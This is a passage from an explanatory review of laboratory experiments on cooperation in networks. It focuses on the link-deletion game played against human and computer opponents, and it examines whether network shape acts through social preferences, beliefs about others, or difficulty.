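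She may be unsure what the others will do even if she thinks they reason well. In a stag hunt, two players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than one who plays safe. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021), in *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games*, found that people do not always choose the efficient action in such games, and stressed players' uncertainty about what others will do. A player in a triangle could likewise delete a link because she thinks her neighbours are nervous.

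Rampal's experiment shows people acting on a belief about others' limits. Players said whether they wanted to move first or second, and the choice of one randomly selected player decided the order. Winning paid 500 units to the first mover and 200 to the second, and losing paid 50. Since the first mover could win only if the opponent made a mistake, a risk-neutral player should want to go first if she thinks the chance of a mistake is above one in three. Players who had practised for 12 rounds chose to go first significantly more often when they knew their opponent was new to the game. Kindness can't explain this, because only one player could win, and whenever an opponent's mistake gave these players a winning position, they went on to win.

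### What the threshold leaves out

The figure of 0.45 is based on the assumptions that a player cares only about her average earnings, that deleting earns exactly 110, and that she gets nothing if she keeps her links and the network collapses. The last two are not quite true in the laboratory game.

A player who deletes one link can sometimes delete another later. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat form a triangle and take turns in that order, and Ann deletes her link with Cat. Ben still has two links, but he can see that Cat and Ann will each delete one of them if he waits. So he deletes one himself and earns 110, whichever he picks. If he deletes his link with Cat, Cat has nothing left to delete, and Ann can delete her link with Ben on her next turn and end up with 220, more than the 200 she could have earned by cooperating.

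Ann cannot plan this, because players do not know the order of turns. If Cat moves before Ben, Cat deletes her link with Ben, and Ben then deletes his link with Ann, who is left with 110. If both orders are equally likely and Ben chooses at random, Ann has a one in four chance of earning 220. Deleting then earns her 137.5 on average, well below 200. Gallo and colleagues set the reward for a deletion close to the value of a link partly to keep this gamble unattractive. On the same assumptions, a reward above 160 would make the gamble worthwhile, although the formal definition allows any reward up to 200.

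Waiting is also less risky than the simple calculation implies. If Ann keeps her links and Cat, who moves last, breaks the triangle, Ann still has at least one link to delete on her next turn and earns 110. If Ben breaks it, she earns 82.5 on average, provided that everyone then acts selfishly and chooses at random when two deletions pay the same. With both corrections, the threshold in the triangle rises from 0.45 to between 0.53 and 0.69, depending on whom she distrusts. So if a selfish player deletes because she doubts the others, her doubts should be rather serious, unless she has done only the simple calculation.

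### What each explanation predicts

Keeping a link always helps the group, since the two players earn a total of 200 points if they keep it, while deleting it earns one of them 110. Whether keeping it also helps a selfish player depends on the network.

| Type of player | Stable network | Unstable network |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, looks ahead and expects others to do so | Keeps all links | Deletes a link |
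| Cares about neighbours' earnings | Keeps all links | May keep all links |
| Sees only that 110 is more than 100 | Deletes a link | Deletes a link |
| Selfish and looks ahead, but doubts the others | Deletes a link if the doubt is large enough | Deletes a link |

In an unstable network, it can matter which link a player deletes. If a fourth player is linked to only one corner of a triangle, the player at that corner should delete that link and keep the other two, so that the triangle survives.

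How kind a player must be to keep a link in an unstable network depends on what she expects her neighbour to do. Suppose two players have a single link between them. If she is sure that he will keep the link, she gains 10 points by deleting it and he loses 100, so she keeps it if she values his points at least a tenth as much as her own. If she is sure that he will delete it, keeping it gives him the 110 points she could have had, so she keeps it only if she values his points as much as her own. Even a fairly kind player may therefore delete a link that she expects to lose.

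Confusion usually reduces cooperation in this game, unlike in the linear public-goods game, because a selfish player who makes a mistake in a stable network deletes a link she should have kept. Partial understanding can have the opposite effect in an unstable network. The middle player in a line of three may see that deleting one link would make her lose the other, but not that her neighbours are about to delete both. She then keeps her links because she expects 200 points instead of 110, and her choice looks the same as a kind player's.

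Deletions in stable networks are just as ambiguous. A player may delete a link because she never looked beyond the 110 points, or because she worked out the whole collapse and concluded that her neighbours had not done so.

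## An experiment with human and computer opponents on the same networks

Gallo and three colleagues had 225 students at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore play the link-deletion game, first with one another, then with computers, and then with one another again. The results have been available as a working paper since May 2023. On RePEc, an online index of economics research, the page for co-author Yohanes Eko Riyanto lists publications up to 2025 but no later version of the paper.

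### The networks and the order of play

The experiment used eleven networks, six of them stable. Three of the stable ones were single rings of three, four and five players, which are low-complexity networks. The other three were sets of rings sharing one central player: two triangles, three triangles, and two rings of four. The single triangle and the linked triangles are also social quilts, where the damage from a deletion stays local.

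These networks let Gallo and colleagues test three predictions. People should delete fewer links in stable networks than in unstable ones. Among stable networks, they should delete the fewest in social quilts if deletion depends on how well the network limits the damage from other people's mistakes, and the fewest in single rings if it depends on how easily a player can foresee a collapse.

All participants played all eleven networks with computers, but only one or two of them with other people:

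| Treatment | Participants | Networks played with other people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | Triangle; an unstable network |
| 2 | 40 | Ring of four; another unstable network |
| 3 | 50 | Ring of five; two linked triangles |
| 4 | 42 | Two linked rings of four; three linked triangles |
| 5 | 30 | Triangle; two linked triangles |
| 6 | 15 | Two linked triangles |

Each treatment had two sessions, which used the networks in opposite orders. In the first five treatments, participants played one round on each network in Phase 1 and three more rounds on the same two networks in Phase 2. They joined a new group and took a random position every round. On her turn, a participant saw the current network but not what the others had done earlier or who would move next.

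Before any of this, the participants played a dictator game, in which each divided one Singapore dollar with a stranger who had no say in the split. They learned the outcome only at the end of the session. Nobody received money from the person she had given to, so she could not expect anything in return. Gallo and colleagues classified a participant as purely selfish if she kept the whole dollar. They also measured attitudes to risk with a series of choices between a safe payment and a gamble. A session took about 75 minutes, and participants earned 21 Singapore dollars on average.

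### Why the participants also played computers

Between the two phases, each participant played one round on each of the eleven networks with computers in all the other positions. The instructions said that every computer would maximise its own expected points and assume that everyone else was doing the same. The computers kept all their links in stable networks, and in unstable ones they deleted the links that selfish, rational players would delete.

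Gallo and colleagues give two reasons for this task. The first is that it helps distinguish altruism from misunderstanding. People who keep all their links in an unstable network may be altruistic, or they may not understand that deleting a link would earn them more. Nobody benefits from a computer's points, so a participant who also keeps all her links when the other players are computers probably hasn't understood.

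The paper's second reason concerns people who delete links in an unstable network, who might have limited reasoning ability or might think that the others do and that the link would not survive anyway. But a selfish player who understands everything also deletes a link in an unstable network, so doing so need not be a mistake. "Unstable" is probably a slip for "stable", since a selfish player who trusts the others' reasoning keeps her links in a stable network. A participant who deletes a link in a triangle with people but keeps it with computers evidently understands the triangle and may have doubted the people. However, playing with computers removes concern for others as well as these doubts, so the comparison can't easily separate the two.

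### Single rings did better than linked rings

Gallo and colleagues analysed 1,501 decisions from the rounds with people, using logit regressions that control for gender, attitude to risk and pure selfishness. The coefficient for stable networks, which measures the change in the log odds of deleting a link, was −0.904, so the odds were about 0.4 times as high as in unstable networks. For example, if people deleted a link in 60% of decisions in unstable networks, they would do so in about 38% in stable ones.

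This difference came almost entirely from Phase 2 and from single rings. The table compares each kind of stable network with unstable networks. A negative coefficient means fewer deletions, and standard errors are in brackets.

| Stable network | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Odds of deleting in Phase 2, relative to unstable networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | −0.568 (0.317) | −1.535 (0.231) | 0.22 |
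| Rings of four and five | −0.221 (0.391) | −1.721 (0.252) | 0.18 |
| Linked rings | 0.689 (0.469) | −0.475 (0.281) | 0.62 |

In Phase 1, none of the three differed significantly from unstable networks at the 5% level, although the triangle came close. In Phase 2, people deleted far fewer links in single rings of every size, but the difference for linked rings was still only marginally significant.

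Among stable networks, with both phases combined, the odds of deleting a link in single rings (the low-complexity networks) were about a third of those in linked rings (coefficient −1.039). Social quilts did not have fewer deletions than other stable networks. The triangle, which is both a social quilt and a single ring, had about as few deletions as the other single rings. In linked triangles, the odds of deletion were about three times those in stable networks that are not social quilts (coefficient 1.134). In Phase 2, people deleted links in linked triangles about as often as in unstable networks.

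Most of the evidence about linked rings comes from linked triangles, because the two linked rings of four produced only 23 of the 1,501 decisions. In Phase 1 they produced six decisions, which is one for each group of seven if nobody sat out. In that case, the first player to move must have deleted a link in every group. Comparisons between networks also often involve different people, since only the 80 participants in treatments 3 and 5 played both a single ring and linked rings with human opponents.

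The label "unstable" also covers more than the two unstable networks on which some games began. Gallo and colleagues classify each decision by the network at that moment, so a triangle counts as unstable as soon as someone has deleted a link. Although most games began on stable networks, players made only 367 decisions in one. A large share of the decisions in "unstable" networks therefore came from players whose stable network had already started to collapse, and the comparison between stable and unstable networks is partly a comparison between intact and broken ones. A player with one link left needs no foresight to see that deleting it earns 110 points and keeping it earns at most 100.

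The small number of decisions in stable networks also implies that cooperation was rare at first. If everyone took part in every Phase 1 round, 77 games began on a stable network, but players made only 120 decisions in these networks. A game in which everybody keeps their links involves at least three decisions, so at least 56 of the 77 networks must have lost a link.

### Selfishness mattered only in Phase 1

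In Phase 1, participants who had kept the whole dollar in the dictator game were more likely to delete links. The coefficient was 0.453 (standard error 0.190), so their odds of deleting were about 1.6 times those of people who had shared. If someone who had shared deleted a link in 60% of her decisions, someone who had kept the whole dollar would do so in about 70%. Gallo and colleagues concluded that people new to the game tend to follow their social preferences rather than work out the equilibrium.

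In Phase 2, people's generosity in the dictator game did not predict their choices (coefficient −0.008, standard error 0.185), but the shape of the network now did.

A change in beliefs could produce this result, even if people did not shift from acting out of kindness to acting on calculation. About 80% of Phase 1 decisions took place in unstable networks, where a kind person may keep a link that a selfish person would delete. But she has to be far kinder to keep it if she thinks her neighbour is about to delete it.

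By Phase 2, participants had repeatedly seen computers delete such links, and had probably seen people do it too. This would give them a good reason to delete first, even if they cared about others as much as before. Their choices in the dictator game would then stop predicting their deletions.

The dictator game also took place shortly before Phase 1 and well before Phase 2. Some people may have behaved consistently with their recent decision about sharing, and this effect could have worn off after eleven rounds with computers.

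### Play with people compared with play with computers

Gallo and colleagues then compared how each participant played the same networks with people and with computers. They called a decision optimal if a computer would have made it in the same position, and tested whether each person's share of optimal decisions differed between human and computer opponents. They also tested whether people deleted more links in stable networks when playing with people than with computers. The z-scores in the table measure the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size. A z-score above about 2 or below about -2 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

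| | Phase 1 compared with computers | Phase 2 compared with computers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of optimal decisions, all networks | −3.538 (82 observations) | −1.006 (171) |
| Deletions, stable networks | 3.704 (78) | 1.346 (161) |
| Deletions, social quilts | 2.865 (47) | 1.395 (98) |
| Deletions, low-complexity networks | 3.715 (76) | 1.313 (160) |

In Phase 1, participants made fewer optimal decisions and deleted more links they should have kept when playing with people than when they later played with computers. In Phase 2, the differences were in the same direction but no longer significant. Gallo and colleagues took this to suggest that social preferences and/or beliefs about others' limits are "second-order considerations" in determining cooperation.

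That conclusion applies only to people who have had practice. In Phase 1, the same comparison showed a clear difference, and people's choices in the dictator game predicted what they did in the network game. Even for Phase 2, finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than measuring a difference close to zero would be.

The comparison also mainly covers single rings. In Phase 1, 76 of the 82 observations included decisions in a single ring, as did 160 of the 171 in Phase 2. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about linked rings, where cooperation was poor.

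In linked rings, a participant who deleted a link with people but not with computers could also have done so because she was in a different position. In the computer task, she always took a position with the most links, which in linked rings is the centre. With people, her position was random and usually elsewhere. In two linked triangles, the central player has four links and can lose all of one triangle while keeping the other, whereas each of the other four players has only two links and could lose both. Single rings don't have this problem, since every position in them is the same.

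### What else changed between the phases

Every participant played with computers between Phase 1 and Phase 2. The difference between Phase 1 and the computer task could therefore reflect the change of opponent or the experience people had gained by then. Better play in Phase 2 could come from the computer task or from having played more rounds. Gallo and colleagues can't separate these effects because they had no treatment in which people went straight from Phase 1 to Phase 2. They describe the computer task as a way for participants to learn, and it may well have been, but it was also meant to measure what participants already understood.

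The computer task could also change what participants thought of one another, because everyone had just practised on all eleven networks with opponents who played optimally. A participant who had understood the triangle from the start, but had deleted a link in Phase 1 because she doubted her neighbours, now had less reason to doubt them. In Phase 2, she would appear to play the same way as someone who had only just understood the triangle.

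The last round of Phase 2 gave participants even more reason to revise their beliefs. The main text describes the groups as reshuffled after each network, but according to the instructions in the appendix, the experimenters formed the groups for this round by ranking participants on their earnings in the computer task and putting people with similar rankings together. They explained this to participants beforehand, with an example of a ranking. Participants could therefore expect their neighbours to have done about as well in the computer task as they thought they had done themselves.

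If doubts about others' reasoning caused many of the deletions in Phase 1, telling strong players that their neighbours are strong should remove these doubts and bring play with people closer to play with computers. Gallo and colleagues did find a smaller difference between the two in Phase 2, but they took it as a sign that such beliefs are not very important.

Sorting people by ability can also reduce the measured rate of deletion without changing anyone's behaviour, because the rate covers only decisions made in stable networks, and a network stops counting as stable once somebody deletes a link. Suppose six people play in two triangles, and three of them always keep their links while the other three always delete one. If the three keepers play together, all three of their decisions are made in a stable network. Only one of the deleters' decisions is, since the first deleter to move breaks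 the network. One of the four decisions counted is therefore a deletion, although half of the players always delete.

If two keepers are instead grouped with one deleter, and one keeper with two deleters, both triangles break. The keepers together make only 1.33 decisions on average before that happens, so the two deletions make up 60% of all decisions in stable networks. The same six people appear much more cooperative when the experimenter sorts them.

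Only one of the three rounds in Phase 2 used sorted groups, so sorting can't account for the whole improvement unless its effect in that round was very large. It also doesn't explain why single rings improved so much more than linked rings. Separate results for the sorted round and the two rounds before it would show how much of the improvement depends on sorting.

### Other reasons to delete links in linked rings

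If everyone keeps their links, each player in a single ring earns 200 points. In two linked triangles, the central player earns 400 and the others earn 200, and in three linked triangles the central player earns 600. A participant who dislikes earning less than others might therefore delete a link because the outcome seems unfair to her.

Whether this motive makes sense depends on how far ahead she looks. Suppose an outer player deletes her link with the centre, her triangle collapses, and each of its three members deletes one link. She ends up with 110 points. The centre gets 110 points from this triangle and 200 from the other, so is still 200 points ahead of her. The outer player has lost 90 points and is now also behind the two players in the other triangle. Other orders of play can narrow her gap with the centre, but deleting a link does not reliably make the outcome more equal.

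The motive is much stronger for someone who looks only at the immediate effect. Deleting her link with the centre raises her own total from 200 to 210 and lowers the centre's from 400 to 300, so the centre's lead shrinks from 200 points to 90. In a single triangle, where she and her two neighbours would otherwise be equal, deleting a link puts her 110 points ahead of one neighbour and 10 ahead of the other.

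In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player this short-sighted keeps her links in a single triangle if β, her dislike of being ahead, is above one sixth. In two linked triangles, an outer player deletes her link with the centre for every α and β that the model allows. Her decision is no harder in the linked triangles, and she foresees equally little in both networks. Yet a player with β above one sixth cooperates in the single triangle and not in the linked ones. Gallo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how easily participants can see the consequences of a deletion.

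A dislike of inequality does not easily explain the change over time, because it should have made people keep their links in single rings from the beginning. In Phase 1, they did so hardly more often than in unstable networks. It may still explain some of the deletions in linked rings. It would support this explanation if outer players deleted more links than central players, particularly links with the centre.

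### The instructions, the time limit and a lost measurement

Participants had to pass a quiz about earnings before Phase 1. Two of its questions asked what the participant would earn in a triangle. In the first, nobody deleted a link, and the correct answer was 200 points. In the second, she deleted a link, the other two players each deleted one in turn, and the correct answer was 110.

Everybody had therefore followed the collapse of a triangle and calculated how much they would lose from it before making any decisions. This may be why the triangle was the only stable network with even marginally fewer deletions in Phase 1. Either the triangle's complexity number or the quiz could explain the difference, so its results are not a clean test of the theory. The rings of four and five are a better test, although someone who remembered the quiz could apply the same reasoning to them.

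A worked example in the instructions could have had the opposite effect. In it, the player labelled "you" deletes one link, keeps two others and finishes with 310 points. Two other players delete nothing and finish with 200 points and zero. The example was meant to explain the scoring, but participants could easily conclude from it that deleting links earns more points and that other people will do it. Practice with the computers would correct this impression in stable networks, so this is another way deletions could fall from one phase to the next without people getting better at reasoning ahead.

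Participants had 60 seconds for each decision. If they chose nothing, the software recorded that they had kept all their links, so someone who was still thinking or had stopped paying attention would count as cooperative. Liu and Riyanto (2017), in *The limit to behavioral inertia and the power of default*, tested how default options affect participation in a public good, and noted that people's reluctance to switch from a default is well documented. The default in the network experiment was weaker, since it took effect only when time ran out.

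The time limit probably did not create the advantage of single rings. If linked rings are harder to think about, more people should run out of time there, which would increase the number of kept links and make linked rings look more cooperative than they are. In unstable networks, however, a participant who ran out of time would look like someone who kept her links out of kindness.

Gallo and colleagues also planned to measure backward induction directly. Near the end of the session, each participant played a counting game with a computer. They took turns adding 1 or 2 to a counter that started at zero, and whoever reached 21 won. The computer moved first and chose at random. A participant who reasons backwards from 21 can see that she will win every time if she always brings the counter to a multiple of three.

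Because of a coding error, the software saved only the game's final result and not the moves. Gallo and colleagues left the game out of their analysis because luck can play a large part in who wins. A participant who chose at random until the counter reached 16, and played perfectly from there, would win more than 80% of the time. With a record of every move, the researchers could have identified participants who reason backwards well. If these participants had deleted links in stable networks with human partners but not with computers, their deletions would be hard to attribute to confusion.

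## Whether network shape works through preferences, beliefs or difficulty

People in the link-deletion experiment may have cooperated less in linked rings because these networks were harder to think through, or because the central player earned more than everyone else. Comparisons between networks often leave the cause unclear, because a new shape can change whom a player's choice helps, what she expects of others and how hard it is to find a good choice.

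The three explanations of cooperation predict different effects for some changes of shape:

| Change | If players care about their neighbours' earnings | If players act on beliefs about others | If players struggle with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player has more neighbours | She gives more, provided her gift reaches more people at no extra cost | It depends on how many neighbours she expects to respond | She may use her number of links as a rule of thumb |
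| The network grows, but she has as many neighbours as before | No change | She gives less if she fears that distant defections will spread | More mistakes, but only if her best choice depends on the whole network |
| The network becomes more irregular | Giving varies with position | She gives less if she can't tell what others will regard as their fair share | More mistakes and simpler rules |

In Zhang and He's study, central players gave more, as expected if people care about their neighbours (first row). Whether shape affects difficulty (last column) depends on the game. It shouldn't make a selfish player's choice harder in a linear public-goods game, where giving nothing is always best. It can in the favour-exchange game, and the idea of low-complexity networks relies on this.

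### The prisoner's dilemma on fixed networks

In *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks* (Cassar, 2007), groups of 18 people played 80 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The local network was a ring in which each player was linked to the two nearest people on either side. The small-world network was the same ring with a few links moved to create shortcuts, and in the random network all the links were random. People cooperated significantly less in the small-world network than in the other two.

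Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, doubt that network shape caused the gap between Cassar's networks. Groups that start out more cooperative tend to stay that way, so adding up 80 rounds can make a chance difference at the start look like strong evidence. The gap was about as large in the first 20 rounds as at the end. With only three groups on each network, chance is a plausible explanation, though a network could also affect behaviour within 20 rounds.

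Cassar also ran a coordination game, in which players do best by making the same choice as their neighbours. People in small-world networks chose the option that was best for everyone significantly more often than people in the other networks. So a network shape that helps people coordinate does not necessarily help them cooperate when defecting pays more.

A much larger experiment found that network shape had no effect on cooperation. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reported on 1,229 students from 42 Spanish high schools. Of these, 625 played on a square grid, where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 played on an irregular network, where people had between 2 and 16. Each student made one choice per round, which applied to all their neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7 units, defecting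 against a cooperator paid 10, and anyone facing a defector got nothing.

Cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40%, then slowly to about 30%, and the curves for the two networks were nearly identical. Cooperation also did not clearly depend on how many neighbours a student had, though few students had many. When the students later played with new neighbours every round, cooperation was low from the start, but they had already played 51 rounds.

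Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute this to how people reacted to their neighbours. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected were, if anything, less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had. The students could see their neighbours' earnings but did not seem to use this information. If people react mainly to the proportion of neighbours who cooperate, the number of neighbours they have matters little.

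The result is weaker evidence about concern for others than it may seem. In Zhang and He's star, the central player's contribution helped three people at the same cost as helping one. In the Spanish experiment, each extra neighbour added another prisoner's dilemma with its own cost of cooperating, so a student with 16 neighbours could help more people than a student with two but had to give up more to do it. Someone who weighs others' gains against her own losses would have no particular reason to cooperate more in the better-connected position.

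### When benefits are large enough

In 2014, Rand, Nowak and colleagues, in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that earlier experiments had mostly used the wrong payoffs. Mathematical models of evolution, in which players copy successful neighbours, predict that a fixed network sustains cooperation only if

b/c > k

where k is the number of neighbours, b is the benefit each of them receives, and c is what the cooperator pays per neighbour. Most earlier experiments did not meet this condition. The Spanish one did, but Rand and colleagues point out that it had only one group on each network.

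The experimenters first had 109 people at Yale University play 50 rounds in rings where everyone had two neighbours and the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating (b/c) was 6. Cooperation stayed high when people kept their positions, and declined when the experimenters reshuffled everyone each round. They then recruited 1,163 people online and varied both b/c and the number of neighbours (k) between 2, 4 and 6, with four sessions for each combination. Players did not know that the game would last 15 rounds. In the second half of the game, cooperation was stable among players who kept their positions if b/c was greater than k, and kept falling otherwise. Cooperation also fell in reshuffled groups, even where b/c was greater than k.

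Cooperators formed clusters in the networks that met the condition, so they benefited from one another. Cooperators whose neighbours had all cooperated also switched to defection less often in these networks, 5.1% of the time compared with 14.1% in the others.

This is good evidence that fixed links can sustain cooperation, but several kinds of player would follow the same rule. Suppose each neighbour gets 60 points when a player cooperates, and cooperating costs her 10 points per neighbour. With four neighbours she pays 40, so she comes out ahead if just one of them cooperates. With six she pays 60, so one cooperating neighbour only covers her cost. Rand and colleagues suggest that some people may be willing to cooperate as long as they don't end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. This preference has the same threshold as the evolutionary model.

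A selfish player's beliefs about her neighbours can produce the same threshold. If she expects her cooperation to persuade one neighbour to cooperate for one extra round, then with four neighbours she gives up 40 points now to gain 60 later, but with six she makes no profit. Rand and colleagues argue that repeated play can't be the main cause, because cooperation also declined among fixed neighbours when benefits were low. But this selfish player would also stop cooperating in those low-benefit networks, and she would stop if the experimenters reshuffled her neighbours.

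A player who learns only from her own earnings might behave similarly. When b/c is greater than k, cooperating costs her less than she gains or loses when one neighbour switches his choice, so she may not notice the cost. This explanation is weaker than the other two because it doesn't explain why cooperation declined after reshuffling, even though the costs and benefits stayed the same.

A simple concern for total earnings fits the results worst. The cost per neighbour was always 10 points, so someone with that concern should respond to the benefit b and ignore the number of neighbours.

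### Whether generosity spreads

Suri and Watts recruited people online to play ten rounds of a linear public-goods game in networks of 24. The networks ranged from four separate groups of six to one with random links, where a player's neighbours were rarely neighbours of each other. Players couldn't tell one network from another, because everyone had five neighbours and saw only those five.

This removes any difference in how hard the network is to understand. It also removes any difference in whom a gift helps, since each gift reached five neighbours in every network. Shape could affect contributions only through neighbours' responses to people the player couldn't see. In 23 games, contributions didn't differ significantly between the five shapes in any round.

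Suri and Watts tested whether a generous person could start a chain reaction. Without telling the participants, they put computer players in four positions in the network, and almost every participant had exactly one as a neighbour. The computers always gave everything in some games and always gave nothing in others. Participants gave more when the neighbouring computer gave everything and less when it gave nothing, so they were conditional cooperators. But the effect was no larger in tightly knit networks, where a player's neighbours could also influence each other.

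In another 20 games, the four generous computers sat in two adjacent pairs, so some people had two as neighbours and others had none. People with two gave more than people in all-human games, but less than people with one. Suri and Watts think that too much generosity nearby tempts people to free ride. People two links away from the computers gave slightly less than those in the same positions in all-human games.

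*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* also reports that cooperation and selfishness spread from person to person in relatively fixed networks. The two results are compatible because a player can influence her neighbours without influencing their neighbours. If influence fades this quickly, the shape of the wider network should have little effect on conditional cooperators who can't see it.

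### A norm that disappears in irregular networks

Gallo and Yan (2023), in *Efficiency and Equilibrium in Network Games*, found a large effect of shape in a game where players could see the whole network and the equilibrium depended on it. Each player chose an effort e between 0 and 100. In three of the four networks, she earned

20e − e²/2 + 0.1 × e × (sum of her neighbours' efforts)

A selfish player does best by choosing 20 plus a tenth of her neighbours' combined effort. In a ring, where each player has two neighbours, everyone chooses 25 in equilibrium, because 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 25. But everyone would earn more if they all chose 33. Gallo and Yan call a shared habit of choosing more than the equilibrium effort a collaborative norm.

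The 2015 working paper, Gallo and Yan's *Efficiency and equilibrium in network games*, describes the experiment, which had 234 participants recruited online and six sessions for each network. Participants played 40 rounds on the same network, were randomly assigned a position each round, and had 20 seconds per decision. The wheel was a ring of eight people with a ninth in the middle linked to all of them. The network of 15 had two clusters joined by a single player. The table shows average effort in the last ten rounds.

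| Network | Position | Equilibrium | Best for the group | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 9 | Any | 25 | 33 | 29.3 |
| Wheel of 9 | Hub | 44 | 100 | 51.0 |
| | Rim | 31 | 66 | 34.9 |
| Network of 15 | Best-connected players | 38 | 100 | 39.2 |
| | Joining player | 28 | 60 | 29.9 |
| | Peripheral players | 28 | 60 | 27.9 |

In the ring, people's efforts were about halfway between the equilibrium and the level that was best for the group. In the wheel, they were little more than a tenth of the way from the equilibrium to that level, and in the networks of 15 and 21 people, they were statistically indistinguishable from the equilibrium in every position.

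Players on the rim of the wheel exceeded the equilibrium by 3.9 units and players in the ring by 4.3, so they were almost equally generous in absolute terms. The norm was much weaker in the wheel only relative to the possible gains, which were much larger there. Breaking an ambitious norm was also more profitable in the wheel. If everyone in the ring chooses 33, a player who cuts her effort to 27 raises her earnings by about 6%. If everyone in the wheel makes the best effort for the group, a player on the rim who cuts hers from 66 to 43 raises her earnings by about 39%. This temptation may have kept efforts in the wheel far below the best level, even if everyone understood the network. Despite the norm, total earnings in the ring and wheel were no higher than in equilibrium, because efforts varied so much.

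The disappearance of the norm in the larger networks is harder to explain by temptation alone, because choosing slightly above the equilibrium reduces a player's payoff only slightly in any network. Gallo and Yan favour difficulty as the explanation, and they have some direct evidence that people simplified. The network of 21 had two clusters joined by a chain of three players. All three had two links, but in equilibrium the middle player should choose 33, the same as a player with one link, while the other two should choose 38. The middle players chose 39.0 on average, close to the 40.8 of their neighbours in the chain and above the 34.6 of players with one link. When asked how they had decided, about two thirds of those who answered in the two larger networks mentioned their number of links, and nobody mentioned their neighbours' links.

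This shows that people used a rule of thumb, but not that the rule caused the norm to break down. A person who chooses her effort by counting her links could still add five units to benefit the group. The difficulty may be agreeing on a norm. In a ring, a player can ask what would happen if everybody chose the same number. In an irregular network, she and everyone else need a different number for each position. Selfish players don't need to agree on a norm, since each can reach the equilibrium by adjusting to what her neighbours have been doing.

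A loss of trust could have the same effect. A player might work out a good norm but doubt that the others have, which would be a belief about their limits. The number of people to trust can't easily explain the result, because the network of 15 had only nine players, as many as the ring, with each often filling two matching positions. Participants' answers to a general question about trusting people didn't significantly predict their efforts in the irregular networks, but trusting strangers in general is different from expecting them to work out a norm.

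Reciprocity may also be weaker in an irregular network. If a player in a ring sees a neighbour choose 20, she knows he is doing less than his share. In the larger networks, an effort of 30 might be generous in one position and selfish in another, so conditional cooperators can't easily tell whom or what to match. All three accounts predict that efforts fall towards the equilibrium. Announcing a suitable effort for every position would make the norm easier to find and violations easier to recognise, but it wouldn't change the temptation to break the norm.

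### Changing what players know

Experimenters can also keep the network fixed and change what players know about it. In *Experimental Games on Networks*, Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014) studied two-action games in which players had either complete or partial knowledge of the network. According to Gallo and Yan, partial knowledge made it harder to coordinate on an efficient equilibrium. Even selfish players can sustain such an equilibrium, so a failure to reach it needn't mean that players cared less about each other. But partial knowledge makes the game harder to analyse and others' choices harder to predict, so this comparison can't separate the effects of difficulty and beliefs.

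Boosey (2013), in *Essays on Information, Competition, and Cooperation*, varied what players learned between rounds of a linear public-goods game in a ring of six. Many people behaved as free riders under one kind of information and as conditional cooperators or unconditional givers under another. In Boosey's model, someone with fixed preferences can switch in this way because the information affects what she responds to. The type of behavior a person shows in one network game is therefore an unreliable guide to her preferences.

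The model predicted behaviour less well when Boosey changed the network's shape. Across five networks, the same people acted against several of its predictions for someone with fixed social preferences. Boosey also found that free riders and unconditional givers settled into steady behaviour faster than conditional cooperators and helped their neighbours do the same. So two networks with the same mixture of people could produce different contributions depending on who is linked to whom.

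Caria and Fafchamps (2014), in *Cooperation and Expectations in Networks*, looked at expectations more directly. Farmers in rural India played a one-shot public-goods game in stars of eight players. Each had three notes worth 50 rupees. In the version with the lower return, giving a note left the giver 20 rupees worse off and each neighbour 30 better off. A note from the centre therefore brought the others 210 rupees in total, while a note from the edge brought them 30. Before learning their positions, the farmers said what they would give at the edge, and what they would give at the centre for each possible average contribution from the edge.

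A farmer who cared about total earnings should have given far more at the centre than at the edge. She would give everything at the centre if she valued a neighbour's rupee at a tenth or more of her own, but at the edge she would have to value it at two thirds or more. Yet centre players gave about as much as the average edge player, roughly half their notes. Inequality aversion doesn't predict this either. If the edge players give one note each, the centre player still earns more than they do after giving all three of hers, so by Fehr and Schmidt's formula she should give all three if her β is above 0.4 and otherwise none.

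The farmers seem to have followed a rule of matching the others, and on average they expected the player at the centre to do the same. Caria and Fafchamps suggest that players at the centre feel guilty if they give others less than those others expect. In some sessions, they told the farmers what the group on average expected the central player to give. Contributions then matched the expectation in 42% of decisions, 6 to 7 percentage points more than when the farmers weren't told. When giving became cheaper, the share rose to 53% among farmers who understood the game well.

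The effect of the price suggests that these farmers weighed a real wish to meet expectations against money. But most of the matching occurred without disclosure, and people may also take a number read out to them as a sign that the experimenter wants them to use it. Disclosure did not raise contributions. Caria and Fafchamps also tried to shift some farmers' expectations to see whether contributions would follow, but the averages they disclosed barely changed.

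### What a change of shape can identify

Experimenters can show that network shape affects cooperation by assigning people to networks at random and running enough groups. They can also reject explanations that predict the wrong pattern. For example, the Indian farmers' choices are evidence against a simple concern for total earnings, and efforts in the network of 21 are evidence against the idea that people calculated the equilibrium from the whole map.

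Differences in behaviour between networks are harder to attribute to one cause because even one extra link changes several things. Suppose six players in a ring are playing a linear public-goods game, and an experimenter adds a link between two who are opposite each other. Each of the two can now help three people instead of two. Each also has one more person whose behaviour she must predict and who might repay her generosity, and her position now differs from those of the other four players. If both give more, they may care about each other, expect something in return, or think that a player with more links is supposed to give more. The shape of the network alone can't show which explanation is right, but asking each player what she expects the other to give would help.

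## What changing the opponent can and cannot separate

Gallo and colleagues used computer opponents that played optimally, which removed both concern for others and doubts about other players' reasoning. The difference between play with people and play with computers therefore doesn't show how much each contributed.

In a stable network, the two effects change the rate of deletion in opposite directions. Suppose that 15 out of 100 people don't foresee that a triangle will collapse but keep their links with people out of kindness, so they delete links when they play with computers. Suppose another 15 understand the triangle but delete links with people because they doubt other people's reasoning, so they keep their links with computers. The overall rate of deletion is the same with both kinds of opponent, although 30 people have changed their behaviour.

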